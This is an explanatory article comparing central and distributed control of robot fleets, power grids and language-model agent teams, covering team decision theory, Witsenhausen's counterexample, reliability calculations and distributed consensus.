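# Central and distributed control of many machines: coordination, adaptability and failure

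## What central and distributed control mean

When many machines share a job, they need a way to decide which machine does what, and when. Under central control, one decision-maker gathers information from the machines and decides what each should do. Under distributed control, the machines decide for themselves, using what they sense nearby and the messages they exchange. Many working systems mix the two. The machines, or "units", may be robots, vehicles or software agents, which are programs that use a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to work through a task step by step. Engineers have argued over which kind of control to use since at least the 1960s, first for communication networks, later for robot teams and power grids, and in the last few years for teams of language-model agents.

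### One order, two ways to run a warehouse

A warehouse might have twenty robots, each able to drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a workstation, where a person picks items off it and packs them. Suppose a customer orders a kettle and a lamp. *SOAR* (2026), a study of scheduling in such warehouses, lists the decisions this order requires: which workstation gets the order, which shelves supply it, which robot goes to which shelf, and which empty storage place each shelf returns to.

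Suppose one server controls all twenty robots. It tracks the position of every robot and the stock on every shelf. When the order arrives, the server finds a shelf with both items and assigns the order to station 3, where another order needs the same shelf. It picks robot 7, the nearest free one, and sends it a route that avoids the other nineteen. Robot 7 only follows the route. If the server crashes, the robots finish their last commands and soon all stand still.

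Without the server, the order goes out by radio to all twenty robots. Each robot calculates how long the trip would take from its position and announces the time, and robot 7, with the shortest, takes the job. To avoid collisions, the robots pass round a token, a shared record of planned paths that only one robot may change at a time. Robot 7 waits for the token, adds a path that avoids those already there, and passes the token on. *Dynamic Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Robotic Cellular Warehousing Systems* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a token scheme that handles items customers add to an order already under way. The robot with the order acquires the token and replans from its current position, and in one version other robots can help with the new item while the first keeps the order. Orders finished sooner than under schemes without replanning or help. If robot 7 breaks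 down, the other nineteen can carry on, though one of them has to detect that the kettle will not arrive. If robot 7 breaks down while holding the token, the others cannot plan new paths until they replace the token.

The Kiva system, an early commercial version of such a warehouse, falls between these two. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes a central program, the Job Manager, that assigns each order to a station and chooses the shelf and the robot. The station then sends the robot a request for the shelf. The robot looks up the shelf's location and plans its own path with a standard search algorithm. If two stations need the same shelf, the robot chooses which to visit first.

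### Information, decisions and computing

Whether Kiva counts as central depends on whether one is asking where information is kept, who makes the decisions or where the computing runs. People often treat these separate questions as one.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) defines a system's information structure as which controller has access to what information, and when. Each controller has at least its own past observations and actions, and at most those of every controller. Intermediate arrangements include delayed sharing, where each robot receives the others' data k steps late, and periodic sharing, where all the robots exchange data every k steps. Full sharing does not by itself make control central. Twenty robots with identical data could still make separate decisions, although they would all compute the same plan if they ran identical deterministic software.

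Computing can also be centralised when the information used is local. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes a set of models that Amazon trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of its warehouse robots. One model works from the neighbourhood of each robot, and others work from the whole floor. One data centre could run the neighbourhood model for every robot in the building. Conversely, computing can be spread across many machines while control remains central. Wurman and colleagues note that Kiva's computing can spread over as many servers as necessary, and the Job Manager still does all the allocating. A cloud service on thousands of computers can be one decision-maker in the same way.

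A system can also monitor its machines from one place and control them from another. Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, study a neighbourhood power grid in which software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, and an attacker falsifies the values in one agent's messages. In their earlier tests, observers that each watched a single agent detected the attack best, and no observer detected it reliably without reading the message contents. A central controller has an advantage in responding because it can cut the compromised agent out of the network and hand its work to another. A local controller can warn neighbouring agents, but often has too little information to reassign the work. Frost and Nieße therefore propose using both.

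These distinctions matter most when something breaks. A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system, such as the server in the first warehouse. Wurman and colleagues write that Kiva has "no single point of failure" because one failed robot does not stop the floor as a broken conveyor would. That is true of the robots, but if the Job Manager failed and had no standby, they would get no new work.

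Spare parts do not help against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables them all. FEE's *what does decentralization really mean*, a 2017 essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gives the example of a plane with four engines from one factory, where the same employee put the same fault into each. Twenty robots running the same software version have the same weakness. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023) makes this point about large cloud and mobile networks, whose operators duplicate the components but generally rely on a single codebase and a single control plane (the software that configures everything else).

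A bottleneck, a milder problem, is a part whose limited capacity sets the speed of the whole system. For example, robots may have to wait because the server can plan only so many routes per second.

### Who may message whom

The arrangements differ in which units may exchange messages, and this determines how many links a designer has to provide. In the table, n is the number of units, and a controller is a machine in addition to these n units.

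| Arrangement | Who may message whom | Links | With 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | No unit messages another; a collector may gather results | 0, or n with a collector | 0 or 20 |
| Central control | The controller and each unit (a star) | n | 20 |
| Hierarchy | Each unit and its group controller; each of g group controllers and the top one | n + g | 24 with four groups |
| Distributed control, all pairs | Every unit and every other unit | n(n−1)/2 | 190 |
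| Distributed control, neighbours only | Each unit and k neighbours | nk/2 | 40 with four neighbours |
| Hybrid control | The controller and each unit, plus p pairs of units | n + p | 21 to 210 |

Linking every pair of n units takes n(n−1)/2 links, because each unit has n−1 possible partners and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice. Doubling the number of warehouse robots from 20 to 40 doubles the links in the star network from 20 to 40, but increases those in the all-pairs network from 190 to 780. This is why robots in large groups usually communicate only with their neighbours.

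*Multiple Mobile Robot Systems* (Parker, 2008), a standard handbook chapter, describes weaknesses of central, hierarchical and distributed control. A central controller is a single point of failure, and it is hard to send it the state of the whole team often enough for real-time control. A hierarchy scales better but recovers badly when a robot near the top fails. In a distributed team, no robot depends on another's commands, but the designer has to build the team's goal into every robot's local rules, and changing the goal later may be difficult. Hybrid control is meant to keep local reactions while still letting someone redirect the whole team. Parker also notes that robots can coordinate without messages by sensing the effects of each other's work, so even independent robots may influence one another.

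For language-model agents the definitions are nearly the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. In a centralised team, the central controller is an orchestrator, which splits up the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. In a decentralised team, every agent is linked to every other, and they debate in rounds until they agree on one answer. The paper also separates communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is steering the work. In a debate the agents' messages to each other also steer the work, whereas an orchestrator steers it from one place.

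The number of links between agents is a poor predictor of coordination overhead. Kim and colleagues measure overhead as (T_team − T_single)/T_single, where T is the number of reasoning turns a task takes, so a team that needs three times as many turns as a single agent has an overhead of 200%. Centralised teams had an overhead of 285% and decentralised teams 263%, although the centralised teams' star layout has far fewer links. Hybrid teams reached 515% and independent teams 58%. Overhead depends on how many rounds the team goes through, and an orchestrator that checks every agent's work several times adds many rounds.

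### Baran's three networks

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Paul Baran, an engineer at the US research institute RAND Corporation, who wanted a communication network that would survive a nuclear attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) illustrates three kinds of network. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, forming a star. A decentralised network joins several stars into a larger star, with an extra link that closes a loop. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbours, forming a mesh with no hub.

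Baran then simulated attacks on a mesh of 324 stations and counted the survivors that could still reach the largest connected group. Joining 324 stations takes at least 323 links. With about three times as many, the network withstood very heavy attacks and lost almost nothing beyond the stations destroyed. Linking every pair directly would take 52,326 links, so this robustness needs only a small fraction of the possible links. However, the curves have sharp break-points, beyond which a network that was holding up well deteriorates rapidly. The result also depends on switches that can find any surviving path. When Baran fixed three separate paths in advance for each pair of stations, even slightly unreliable parts caused a marked loss.

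Baran's result concerns only whether messages get through. Even a perfect mesh can have a central server on it, and if that server fails, the mesh will still work but will have nothing useful to deliver.

Usage has changed since Baran. His "decentralised" network is closest to what is now called a hierarchy, while many writers today use "decentralised" for the mesh. Buterin found two popular diagrams online with the labels "decentralised" and "distributed" swapped. *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control* (2025) gives the definitions used in control engineering, where decentralised controllers exchange no information, distributed controllers exchange it with each other, and hierarchical controllers exchange it with a coordinator. In robotics, by contrast, the members of a decentralised team may well send each other messages. Nottingham uses "centralization" to mean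 that one entity or a small group has exclusive power over an Internet function, regardless of the network's structure.

### What to measure

Task quality is how good the result is, such as the share of orders packed or questions answered correctly. Speed is how long the result takes. Overhead is the time, messages and computation used to arrange the work rather than do it. Frost and Nieße record one measure of each for their power grid: the quality of the solution, the time the agents take to reach it and the number of messages.

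The other measures compare performance before and after a change. Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert give formulas for several of them in *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023). They do so because they think researchers tend to assume, without testing, that swarms (large groups of simple robots under distributed control) are robust.

Scalability is how performance changes as the group grows. To measure it, Milner and colleagues divide the percentage change in performance by the percentage change in the number of robots. In their simulated warehouse, robots wander until they find the requested item, then follow neighbours' signals to the delivery area. Five robots delivered 9 items in 500 seconds and ten delivered 18, a score of 1. From 60 robots to 100, deliveries rose only from 65 to 74, a score of about 0.2. With 150 robots, deliveries fell to 69. Milner and colleagues count any positive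 score as scalable, which is a low standard for a buyer because it includes cases where many more robots deliver only a few more items.

Fault tolerance is how well the group works when some of its parts have failed. One formula, which Milner and colleagues call robustness, adds the percentage change in performance to the percentage of units lost. If two robots of twenty fail and deliveries fall by 6%, the score is −6 + 10 = 4, and a positive score passes. If the failed robots block an aisle and deliveries fall by 25%, the score is −15. The formula also works for a controller. If the server counts as one of twenty-one machines and its failure stops all deliveries, the score is about −95. A second formula compares the damaged group with a smaller healthy one, to show whether broken robots do harm by staying on the floor. With both formulas, the type of failure has to be specified, since a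 group may cope with failed motors but not with false messages. A unit that sends false or inconsistent messages has a Byzantine fault.

Adaptability is how well a collection of machines keeps working when its surroundings, tasks or membership change. Milner and colleagues define it more narrowly, for one outside condition at a time. They call a system adaptable if its performance falls by a smaller percentage than the condition changes. This is sensible for small changes, but performance cannot fall by more than 100%, so if the number of obstacles more than doubles, every system meets the definition, even one that has stopped working.

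Oversight is people's ability to see what the machines do, understand it, and correct or stop it. It has no comparable formula, and studies tend to measure substitutes, such as whether an operator detects a fault in time.

### The common belief

People usually describe central control as efficient and distributed control as robust. *Decentralized Control*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, describes distributing control as giving up some overall optimality in exchange for resilience, scalability and lower communication overhead. According to a table on drones in Europhysics News, distributed groups also adapt faster to local changes and degrade gradually, while centrally controlled groups are more predictable and easier to certify.

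A central controller can be more efficient because it can compare different ways of assigning all the jobs. Suppose robot A is 10 metres from the first job and 12 from the second, and robot B is 11 metres from the first and 40 from the second. If the nearest robot takes each job as it comes up, A takes the first, B is left with the second, and together they drive 50 metres. A controller that compares both assignments gives the first job to B and the second to A, for a total of 23 metres. Meseguer Valenzuela and Blanes Noguera (2025), in *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets*, give the same reason for expecting central management to find more efficient plans, and add that the computation it needs grows with the fleet.

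Still, the belief combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Kiva's Job Manager has a central view of the system, but it uses rules of thumb instead of searching for the best overall plan, because orders change too fast and there are too many combinations. *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control* reports that for linear systems, controllers that share predictions with their neighbours can come close to central performance in far less computing time. In one warehouse study that Meseguer Valenzuela and Blanes Noguera review, a decentralised auction scaled worse than the methods it was compared with, although scalability is supposed to be a strength of distributed control. How much spare units improve robustness can partly be calculated, but the rest has to be tested in experiments that change only the control structure and keep the machines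 and task the same.

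## What mathematics says about dividing information

In the 1950s, economists expressed the part of the common belief about efficiency mathematically. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) studies groups whose members share one goal but have different information, and calls such a group a team. Since no member has a private interest, a team can do worse than a single well-informed controller only because of how it divides information.

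Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, sets out the standard model. The world is in state s with probability p(s), and all members of the team agree on these probabilities. Member i observes yᵢ, which depends on s, and follows a rule δᵢ that turns yᵢ into an action. The team receives a payoff u(s, δ₁(y₁), …, δₙ(yₙ)). The designer chooses all n rules in advance to maximize the average payoff, weighted by p(s).

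The designer has to choose the rules together. Suppose two robots must meet at one of two doors, and door A is better. If both rules lead to door B, neither robot gains by changing its rule alone, though both would gain by changing together. Varaiya calls such rules "person-by-person satisfactory" and notes that in suitably smooth and convex problems they are also the best rules.

Now suppose one controller knows all the observations y₁ to yₙ. For any set of rules the team might use, it can calculate what each member would do and order that. Its best result is therefore at least as good as the team's. It may be better, because the order to robot 1 can depend on what robot 2 saw. The general reason, given in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026), is that extra information cannot make the best achievable result worse, because a decision-maker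 can ignore it.

The proof makes three assumptions, none of which real controllers satisfy exactly: that observations reach the controller instantly, that sending messages uses no resources, and that the controller can calculate the best orders however much data it has.

### Two robots and two bits

Two robots leave a depot, each by route A or route B. Each robot sees one bit, which is 1 if its own load is wide and 0 if not. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If both loads are wide, the robots must take different routes; otherwise they must take the same route.

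Without messages, the robots can succeed 3/4 of the time by always taking route A, and no other rules do better. Let route A count as 0 and route B as 1. Let a₀ and a₁ be robot 1's choices after seeing 0 and 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be robot 2's. Success in all four cases requires a₀+b₀, a₀+b₁ and a₁+b₀ to be even and a₁+b₁ to be odd, so the total of the four sums would have to be odd. But that total contains every choice twice, which makes it even, so at least one of the four cases must fail. Choosing at random does not help, because the resulting success rate is an average of the success rates of fixed rules.

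Sending one bit removes the problem. Robot 1 always takes route A and sends its bit to robot 2, which takes route B only if both bits are 1. The success rate is then 1, the same as for a controller that knows both bits.

Delay changes the comparison. Suppose that before the central order arrives, a new coin toss replaces each bit with probability q. Half of these tosses give the old value again, so a bit has changed with probability r = q/2. The controller orders different routes if both old bits were 1, and the same route otherwise:

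- If both old bits were 0, the order fails only if both have changed, so it succeeds with probability 1 − r².
- If one old bit was 1, which happens in two of the four cases, the order fails only if the 0 has changed and the 1 has not. It succeeds with probability 1 − r(1 − r).
- If both old bits were 1, the order succeeds if neither has changed, with probability (1 − r)².

The average over the four cases is 1 − r + r²/2. It falls to 3/4 when r is about 0.29, meaning a new toss replaces each bit about 59% of the time. At higher values of r, the controller does best by sending both robots along route A every time, which the robots could do without the controller.

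A central controller loses its advantage sooner when the task is local. If each robot only has to take the route that matches its own bit, a robot that decides for itself scores 1 and the delayed controller scores 1 − r, so even a short delay makes the controller worse than local decisions.

Messages between robots also take time, but a robot that receives old data can still use what it sees now. The table compares the arrangements on the original task, with the same delay for every message and order.

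| What determines the routes | Success rate | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's current bit, no messages | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A controller with both old bits | 1 − r + r²/2, but at least 3/4 | 0.905 | 0.75 |
| Each robot's current bit and robot 1's old bit | 1 − r/2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Each robot's current bit and both old bits | 1 − r² | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the controller could instead broadcast the old bits and let the robots choose their routes. If both old bits were 1, robot 1 takes route A when its current bit is 1 and route B when it is 0, and robot 2 does the opposite. They fail only if both bits have changed to 0. One of the four combinations of current bits must still fail, but the old bits let the robots choose the least likely one. Most of the delayed controller's loss therefore comes from overriding what the robots can see rather than from the age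 of the shared data.

### How old a wide view can be

Moeller and Krishnamachari work out the trade-off between current and complete information for quantities that change gradually. Two sensors measure independent signals of equal variance σ², which are used to estimate the signals' current average. A current reading from one sensor leaves an error of σ²/4. Readings from both sensors that are τ seconds old leave an error of (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)), where T is the coherence time, a measure of how long past readings remain useful. The single current reading is more accurate once τ exceeds about 0.35T. If T is ten seconds, one current reading is better than two readings that are four seconds old.

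The more the units' decisions interact, the older a central view can be before local information becomes better. In one of Moeller and Krishnamachari's models, each unit has its own demand for a resource and all units share a cost for total use. For a large group, the delay at which local information becomes better is (T/2) ln(1 + g), where g is the weight of the shared cost relative to the individual cost. With equal weights, this is again 0.35T. It rises to 1.15T when the shared cost is weighted nine times as heavily, and with no shared cost, any delay favours local decisions.

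It is often best for each unit to observe its neighbourhood. On a simulated ring of 64 units, Moeller and Krishnamachari kept the network and the delay per link fixed and varied only how far away a unit's surroundings mattered to its decision. As that distance rose from 0.7 to 2 to 6 links, the best range of observation rose from 1 to 2 to 5 links.

These results assume that every reading in a view has the same age, so a unit that looks further also has older knowledge of itself. They don't cover a robot that keeps its own fresh reading and adds old remote ones, which does at least as well as it would with the fresh reading alone. The formulas also use one coherence time for everything. Moeller and Krishnamachari give the example of two servers whose total workload changes slowly while the difference between their workloads changes fast. An old report may still be good for planning total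 capacity when it is useless for deciding which server gets the next job. This is an argument for having a controller make the decisions that depend on slowly changing quantities and leaving the rest to the units.

In *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?*, Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2021) study units that continually correct their own state to match the others' while random disturbances push them apart. Delay limits how strongly the units can correct. In the simplest version, the strength of the correction must stay below π/(2τ), where τ is the delay, or the units overshoot by more each time. Doubling the delay therefore halves the limit. Using data from more neighbours reduces one part of the error, but if each extra link adds delay, it increases another. When delay grows fast enough with the number of links, units that use data only from their nearest neighbours perform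 better than units that use data from all the others. The paper uses "centralized" to mean that every unit receives data from every other, so the result applies to a single server only if the server's delay also grows with the number of units sending it data.

### Actions that carry messages

Radner's best-known result is that if the uncertainty follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, observations are linear and costs are quadratic, then the best rules are linear, meaning that each unit multiplies its observations by fixed numbers. In 1968 the mathematician Hans Witsenhausen constructed a small problem in which units act one after another and the best rules are not linear, contrary to what many engineers had expected.

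A crate sits at a random position on a line, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The first robot measures the position exactly and may move the crate, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance moved. The second robot then measures the new position with a random error of standard deviation 1 metre. It must state where the crate is, for a penalty equal to the square of its mistake. The robots share the total penalty and cannot communicate.

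With the best linear rules the average cost is 0.96, hardly better than the 0.9615 that results if the first robot never moves anything. If the robots instead agree on two places, at +5 and −5 metres, and the first robot takes the crate to the nearer one, the average cost falls to about 0.40. The second robot almost never confuses two places 10 metres apart. With more agreed places, the first robot doesn't have to move the crate as far. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) brought the cost down to 0.167.

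The first robot is now using the crate's position to send a message to the second, but moving the crate adds to the penalty. If the second robot could learn the starting position by radio, the first could leave the crate alone and the penalty would be zero. Varaiya, who calls Witsenhausen's result "perverse", writes that linear rules are optimal again if each unit knows everything that was known to the earlier units whose actions affect what it sees.

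Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear rules are best. Let σ be the standard deviation of the starting position, in units of the second robot's error, and let k² be the weight given to movement. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are best whatever the value of k. For larger σ, they are best only if k is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. In Witsenhausen's example, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, far below the threshold of about 1.98, so nonlinear rules do better. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, had earlier computed solutions consistent with Witsenhausen's observation that linear rules are best for some values of σ and k and nonlinear rules for others.

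Lu and Li also proved that, in the nonlinear region, no rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces is exactly optimal for the first robot, though such rules may still come very close. They cite earlier work by Grover, Park and Sahai, who used structured rules to bound the lowest possible loss to within a constant factor, and by Mitter and Sahai, who showed that the best linear rules can be worse than rounding rules by an arbitrarily large factor. A comparison that allows distributed units only linear rules can therefore greatly exaggerate their loss from not having a controller. In the crate example, such a comparison would give a loss of 0.96, although 0.167 is achievable.

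### The work of finding good rules

Even with simple observations, a designer may have far too many rules to search through. Suppose each of two robots makes five yes-or-no observations and then picks route A or B. Each robot can see 32 combinations, so it has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules, and the two robots together have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of rules. A controller that receives all ten observations can see 1,024 combinations, but it can compare the four pairs of routes separately for each one, which takes 4,096 evaluations. The robots' rules cannot be worked out one combination at a time, because a robot's choice for each combination has to suit everything the other robot might have seen.

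*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general team problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues proved a stronger result for tasks that last many steps. In their model, a decentralised Markov decision process, each unit sees part of the situation, and the units' actions change the situation with known probabilities. Finding the best rules for a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two units, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Such an algorithm does exist for one controller that sees the whole situation. If the controller receives only partial observations, the problem is in PSPACE, an intermediate class that most computer scientists believe to be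 easier than NEXP.

These are worst-case results. They mean that no efficient method will find the best rules for every distributed task, and that a method that works for three robots and ten steps may be useless for thirty robots. A particular task may still be easy. The two-bit task above took one paragraph to solve, and if the robots' jobs hardly affect each other, a designer can treat each robot almost separately. The theorems also concern calculating the rules, which a large central computer can do before the robots start work. Following a finished rule may take only a table look-up. If the robots can share all their observations at every step without penalty or delay, the problem becomes one of central control.

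The theorems do not make central control easy in practice either. Kiva's central program used rules of thumb because it could not find the best overall plan. Varaiya nevertheless concluded from the Gaussian cases that team rules take considerably more computation than central ones, so a designer would use them only where physical or institutional constraints required decisions to be made separately. He suggested that this might explain why only two applied papers were regularly cited by 1972, one about airline reservations and one about a sales organisation.

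Extra information can also hurt when computing is limited, because the decision-maker has to recognise what to ignore. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on ContextBench, a set of programming tasks, and counted how often it chose both the right item to work on and the right type of action. The model was right 63% of the time with only its own limited view, 29% with the full context, and 78% with a short message from a larger model. The sender's ability mattered, since messages written by the small model itself lowered the score from 63% to 57%. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use where the model already did well alone, the larger model's messages reduced its score from 89% to 65%.

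### What to put in a report

Few systems send a controller everything. A robot in an auction sends only a bid, and a language-model agent usually sends a summary. Such a report can be accurate and still useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which was delivered. Each agent correctly puts the probability that they match at 50%, and the two answers together do not help determine whether the connectors match. The agents can settle the question by telling each other the connector types. In a test with several product attributes, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the facts to a language model gave 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three sensors gave independent evidence about the same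 machine.

Asking first can reduce how much agents need to send. Suppose one agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and does not know which entry its partner needs. It must send all 64 bits to guarantee an answer. If the partner first sends the entry's number, which takes 6 bits, the reply takes one bit. Chu and Shen's agents answered all 100 look-up questions this way within a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They answered 74 when the first agent had to send entries without being asked. A more compact code for the table removed the difference on tables of this size.

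Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, ask how much work a report leaves for the coordinator. A service centre has twelve appointments and enough staff for eleven. Each appointment may also have a suitable outside provider, and one such provider is enough to complete the plan. Each of twelve specialist agents reads one appointment's record and may send the coordinator one bit. The bit can answer either "is this particular provider available?" or "is any provider available?" Both answers are accurate, but a yes to the first question completes the plan, while after a yes to the second the coordinator must still open that appointment's record to find the provider's name.

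Suppose each appointment has no provider with probability 0.4, and each of six possible providers with probability 0.1. If all twelve specialists ask about a particular provider, the coordinator gets a name 72% of the time. Otherwise it has to search the records. Over all cases, it opens an average of 0.51 records. If all twelve report general availability, it almost always has to open one record, but never more than one. The average is lowest, at 0.39, when two specialists report availability and ten ask about a particular provider, so identical agents can work better with different instructions. According to Ao and colleagues' formula, two remains the best number to report availability however large the team becomes.

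The reports that let the coordinator complete the most plans immediately may leave it much more work in the remaining cases. In one example, there are a hundred appointments, again one place short, where each has a 10% chance of an outside provider and a hundred names are equally likely. With reports about particular providers, the coordinator completes about 10% of plans at once but opens 9.1 records on average. With availability reports, it almost never finishes at once but opens at most one record. Ao and colleagues prove that the ratio between the numbers of records opened has no upper limit as the problem grows.

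The usefulness of a report also depends on what the other reports contain. Suppose two providers each have one free slot out of a hundred, numbered 00 to 99, and the coordinator must find out whether the slots match by asking about one provider and one slot at a time. Each provider has a specialist who may report one digit of its free slot's number. If both specialists report the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the first digit and the other the second, only one slot can match, and two checks are enough. The first arrangement has an advantage when matches are rare, because differing first digits rule out a match immediately. An experiment that gives one team better-matched reports than another compares information as well as organisation, and critics say some studies of language-model teams confuse the two.

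In Ao and colleagues' tests over 24 assignments, language-model agents opened an average of 1.00 records with the calculated mixture of reports, compared with 1.46 with name reports and 1.58 with availability reports. All the final decisions were correct. They also tested whether a second agent could improve a plan by reviewing it. On eight assignments, a planner that had to answer from the reports alone was right five times. A reviewer with the same reports was also right five times, because the planner had already made the best possible use of them. A reviewer that could open further records was right all eight times, after opening an average of 2.25 more.

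## What mathematics says about failure and agreement

The comparisons above assume that every robot, controller and link works. Reliability calculations instead give each part a probability of working throughout a given period, such as one shift.

### Twenty robots and a server

Suppose each of the twenty warehouse robots works through a shift with probability 0.95, robots fail independently, and the job needs at least fifteen of them. The chance that exactly j robots work is C(20, j) × 0.95^j × 0.05^(20−j), where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j robots from twenty. Adding this up for j = 15 to 20 gives 0.99967, so the team fails on about 0.03% of shifts. If the robots also need a server that works with probability 0.99, the chance of success is 0.99 × 0.99967, and the system fails on about 1.0% of shifts, nearly always because of the server.

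A fault in the software that all the robots run could also stop the whole fleet. If this happens with probability 0.02, each chance of success is multiplied by 0.98, and the failure rates become 3.0% with the server and 2.0% without it. Removing the server then prevents only a third of failures, whereas it made them about thirty times rarer when there was no shared fault.

| Robots needed | No server | Server | No server, shared fault | Server and shared fault |
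|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.5% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 64.5% | 64.9% | 65.2% |

The number of spare robots matters more than the server. If the job needs all twenty robots, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%, even with no server that could fail, compared with 95% for a single robot. Efficiency therefore affects robustness. If distributed control wastes so much driving that the job needs seventeen robots instead of fifteen, the distributed team fails on 1.6% of shifts, compared with 1.0% for the central one.

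Adding a second server reduces the risk of failure less if some causes can stop both. If the two failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) puts common causes at typically a tenth of all failures. If a tenth of one server's failures would also stop the other, both fail with probability of about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.11%, which is eleven times higher. A third identical server lowers this only to 0.10%, because adding copies doesn't reduce the probability of the common cause. Jones recommends using parts with different technologies and manufacturers, in separate places, with no shared power or control. For a robot fleet, that could mean paying for two versions of the software.

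The calculation favors distributed control by assuming that the robots are equally reliable with and without a server. Without one, each robot has to run the coordination software itself, and a mistake in that software is another fault they all share.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

Robots without a server still have to agree on some things, such as a common speed or a time to start. One method is for each robot to repeatedly replace its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, write the rule as xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t), where xⱼ(t) is robot j's value in round t and aᵢⱼ is the weight that robot i gives it. The weights each robot assigns add up to 1, and it gives zero weight to any robot it does not hear from.

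Four robots in a ring, A to D, need to compute their average battery charge. Each receives values only from the two robots beside it, and gives each of those values and its own a weight of 1/3.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 77 | 23 | 59 | 41 |
| 1 | 47 | 53 | 41 | 59 |
| 2 | 53 | 47 | 51 | 49 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 49 | 51 |

The true average is 50, and the largest error falls from 27 to 9, then 3, then 1. No robot has received data directly from the one opposite it or needed a count of the robots.

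If the link between D and A breaks, the ring becomes a line, and the same procedure leads the robots to agree on 48.2. The two robots in the middle have more neighbours, so their charges now have more weight in the result. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis correct this by running the procedure twice in parallel. Each robot counts the values it averages, including its own. One run starts from the robot's charge divided by that count, and the other from 1 divided by the count. Dividing the first result by the second gives 50 again.

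The errors shrink at a rate that depends on how the robots are connected. In the long run, each round multiplies the errors by a factor ρ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, ignoring signs. For the ring of four, ρ is 1/3. For a ring of twenty it is 0.967, so the robots need about 139 rounds to cut the error to a hundredth, and a ring of forty needs about 559. If twenty robots form a four-by-five grid whose opposite edges connect, each has four neighbours and they need about 14 rounds, but the grid has 40 links instead of the ring's 20. If all 190 pairs are linked, one round is enough.

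Where the links go can matter more than how many there are. In *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks*, Olfati-Saber measured the speed of agreement by algebraic connectivity, a related eigenvalue. Replacing some local links with long-range ones raised it a thousandfold or more in some large regular networks, without adding a link. Robots with short-range radios may be unable to make those long-range links. But Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis report that on the worst fixed networks the number of rounds grows roughly as the cube of the number of machines, so doubling the team multiplies the time by about eight. If links can be one-way and keep changing, the time can grow exponentially.

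Averaging tolerates a good deal of delay and some lost messages, but it cannot correct for a robot that sends wrong values. If A's sensor sticks and A sends 77 in every round, the other three robots' values drift towards 77 and stay there.

### What one silent machine can prevent

Averaging also never quite finishes, which is a problem when robots must choose between two options, such as which of two robots enters a narrow aisle. They then need consensus in the strict sense, where each starts with a preference for 0 or 1 and all that decide must choose the same value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no procedure can guarantee a decision if even one unit may stop.

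The proof assumes that units follow deterministic rules and have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs. Messages arrive intact and exactly once, but may take any length of time. At most one unit stops, without notice, so the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. A rule that always picks 0 does not count as a solution, because both outcomes must be possible.

In the proof, a state is bivalent if either decision can still follow from it. Some starting state must be bivalent. If none were, the starting preferences would always fix the outcome. Changing one unit's preference at a time would then turn a start that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, and at some step the outcome would flip. But if the unit whose preference changed at that step sends no messages, the others have the same information in both cases and must reach the same decision.

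From any bivalent state, the system can then deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and reach another bivalent state. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point depend on one unit's next step, and the others could never decide if that unit stopped just then. With unlucky timing, the system can therefore deliver every message and keep every unit running without ever reaching a decision.

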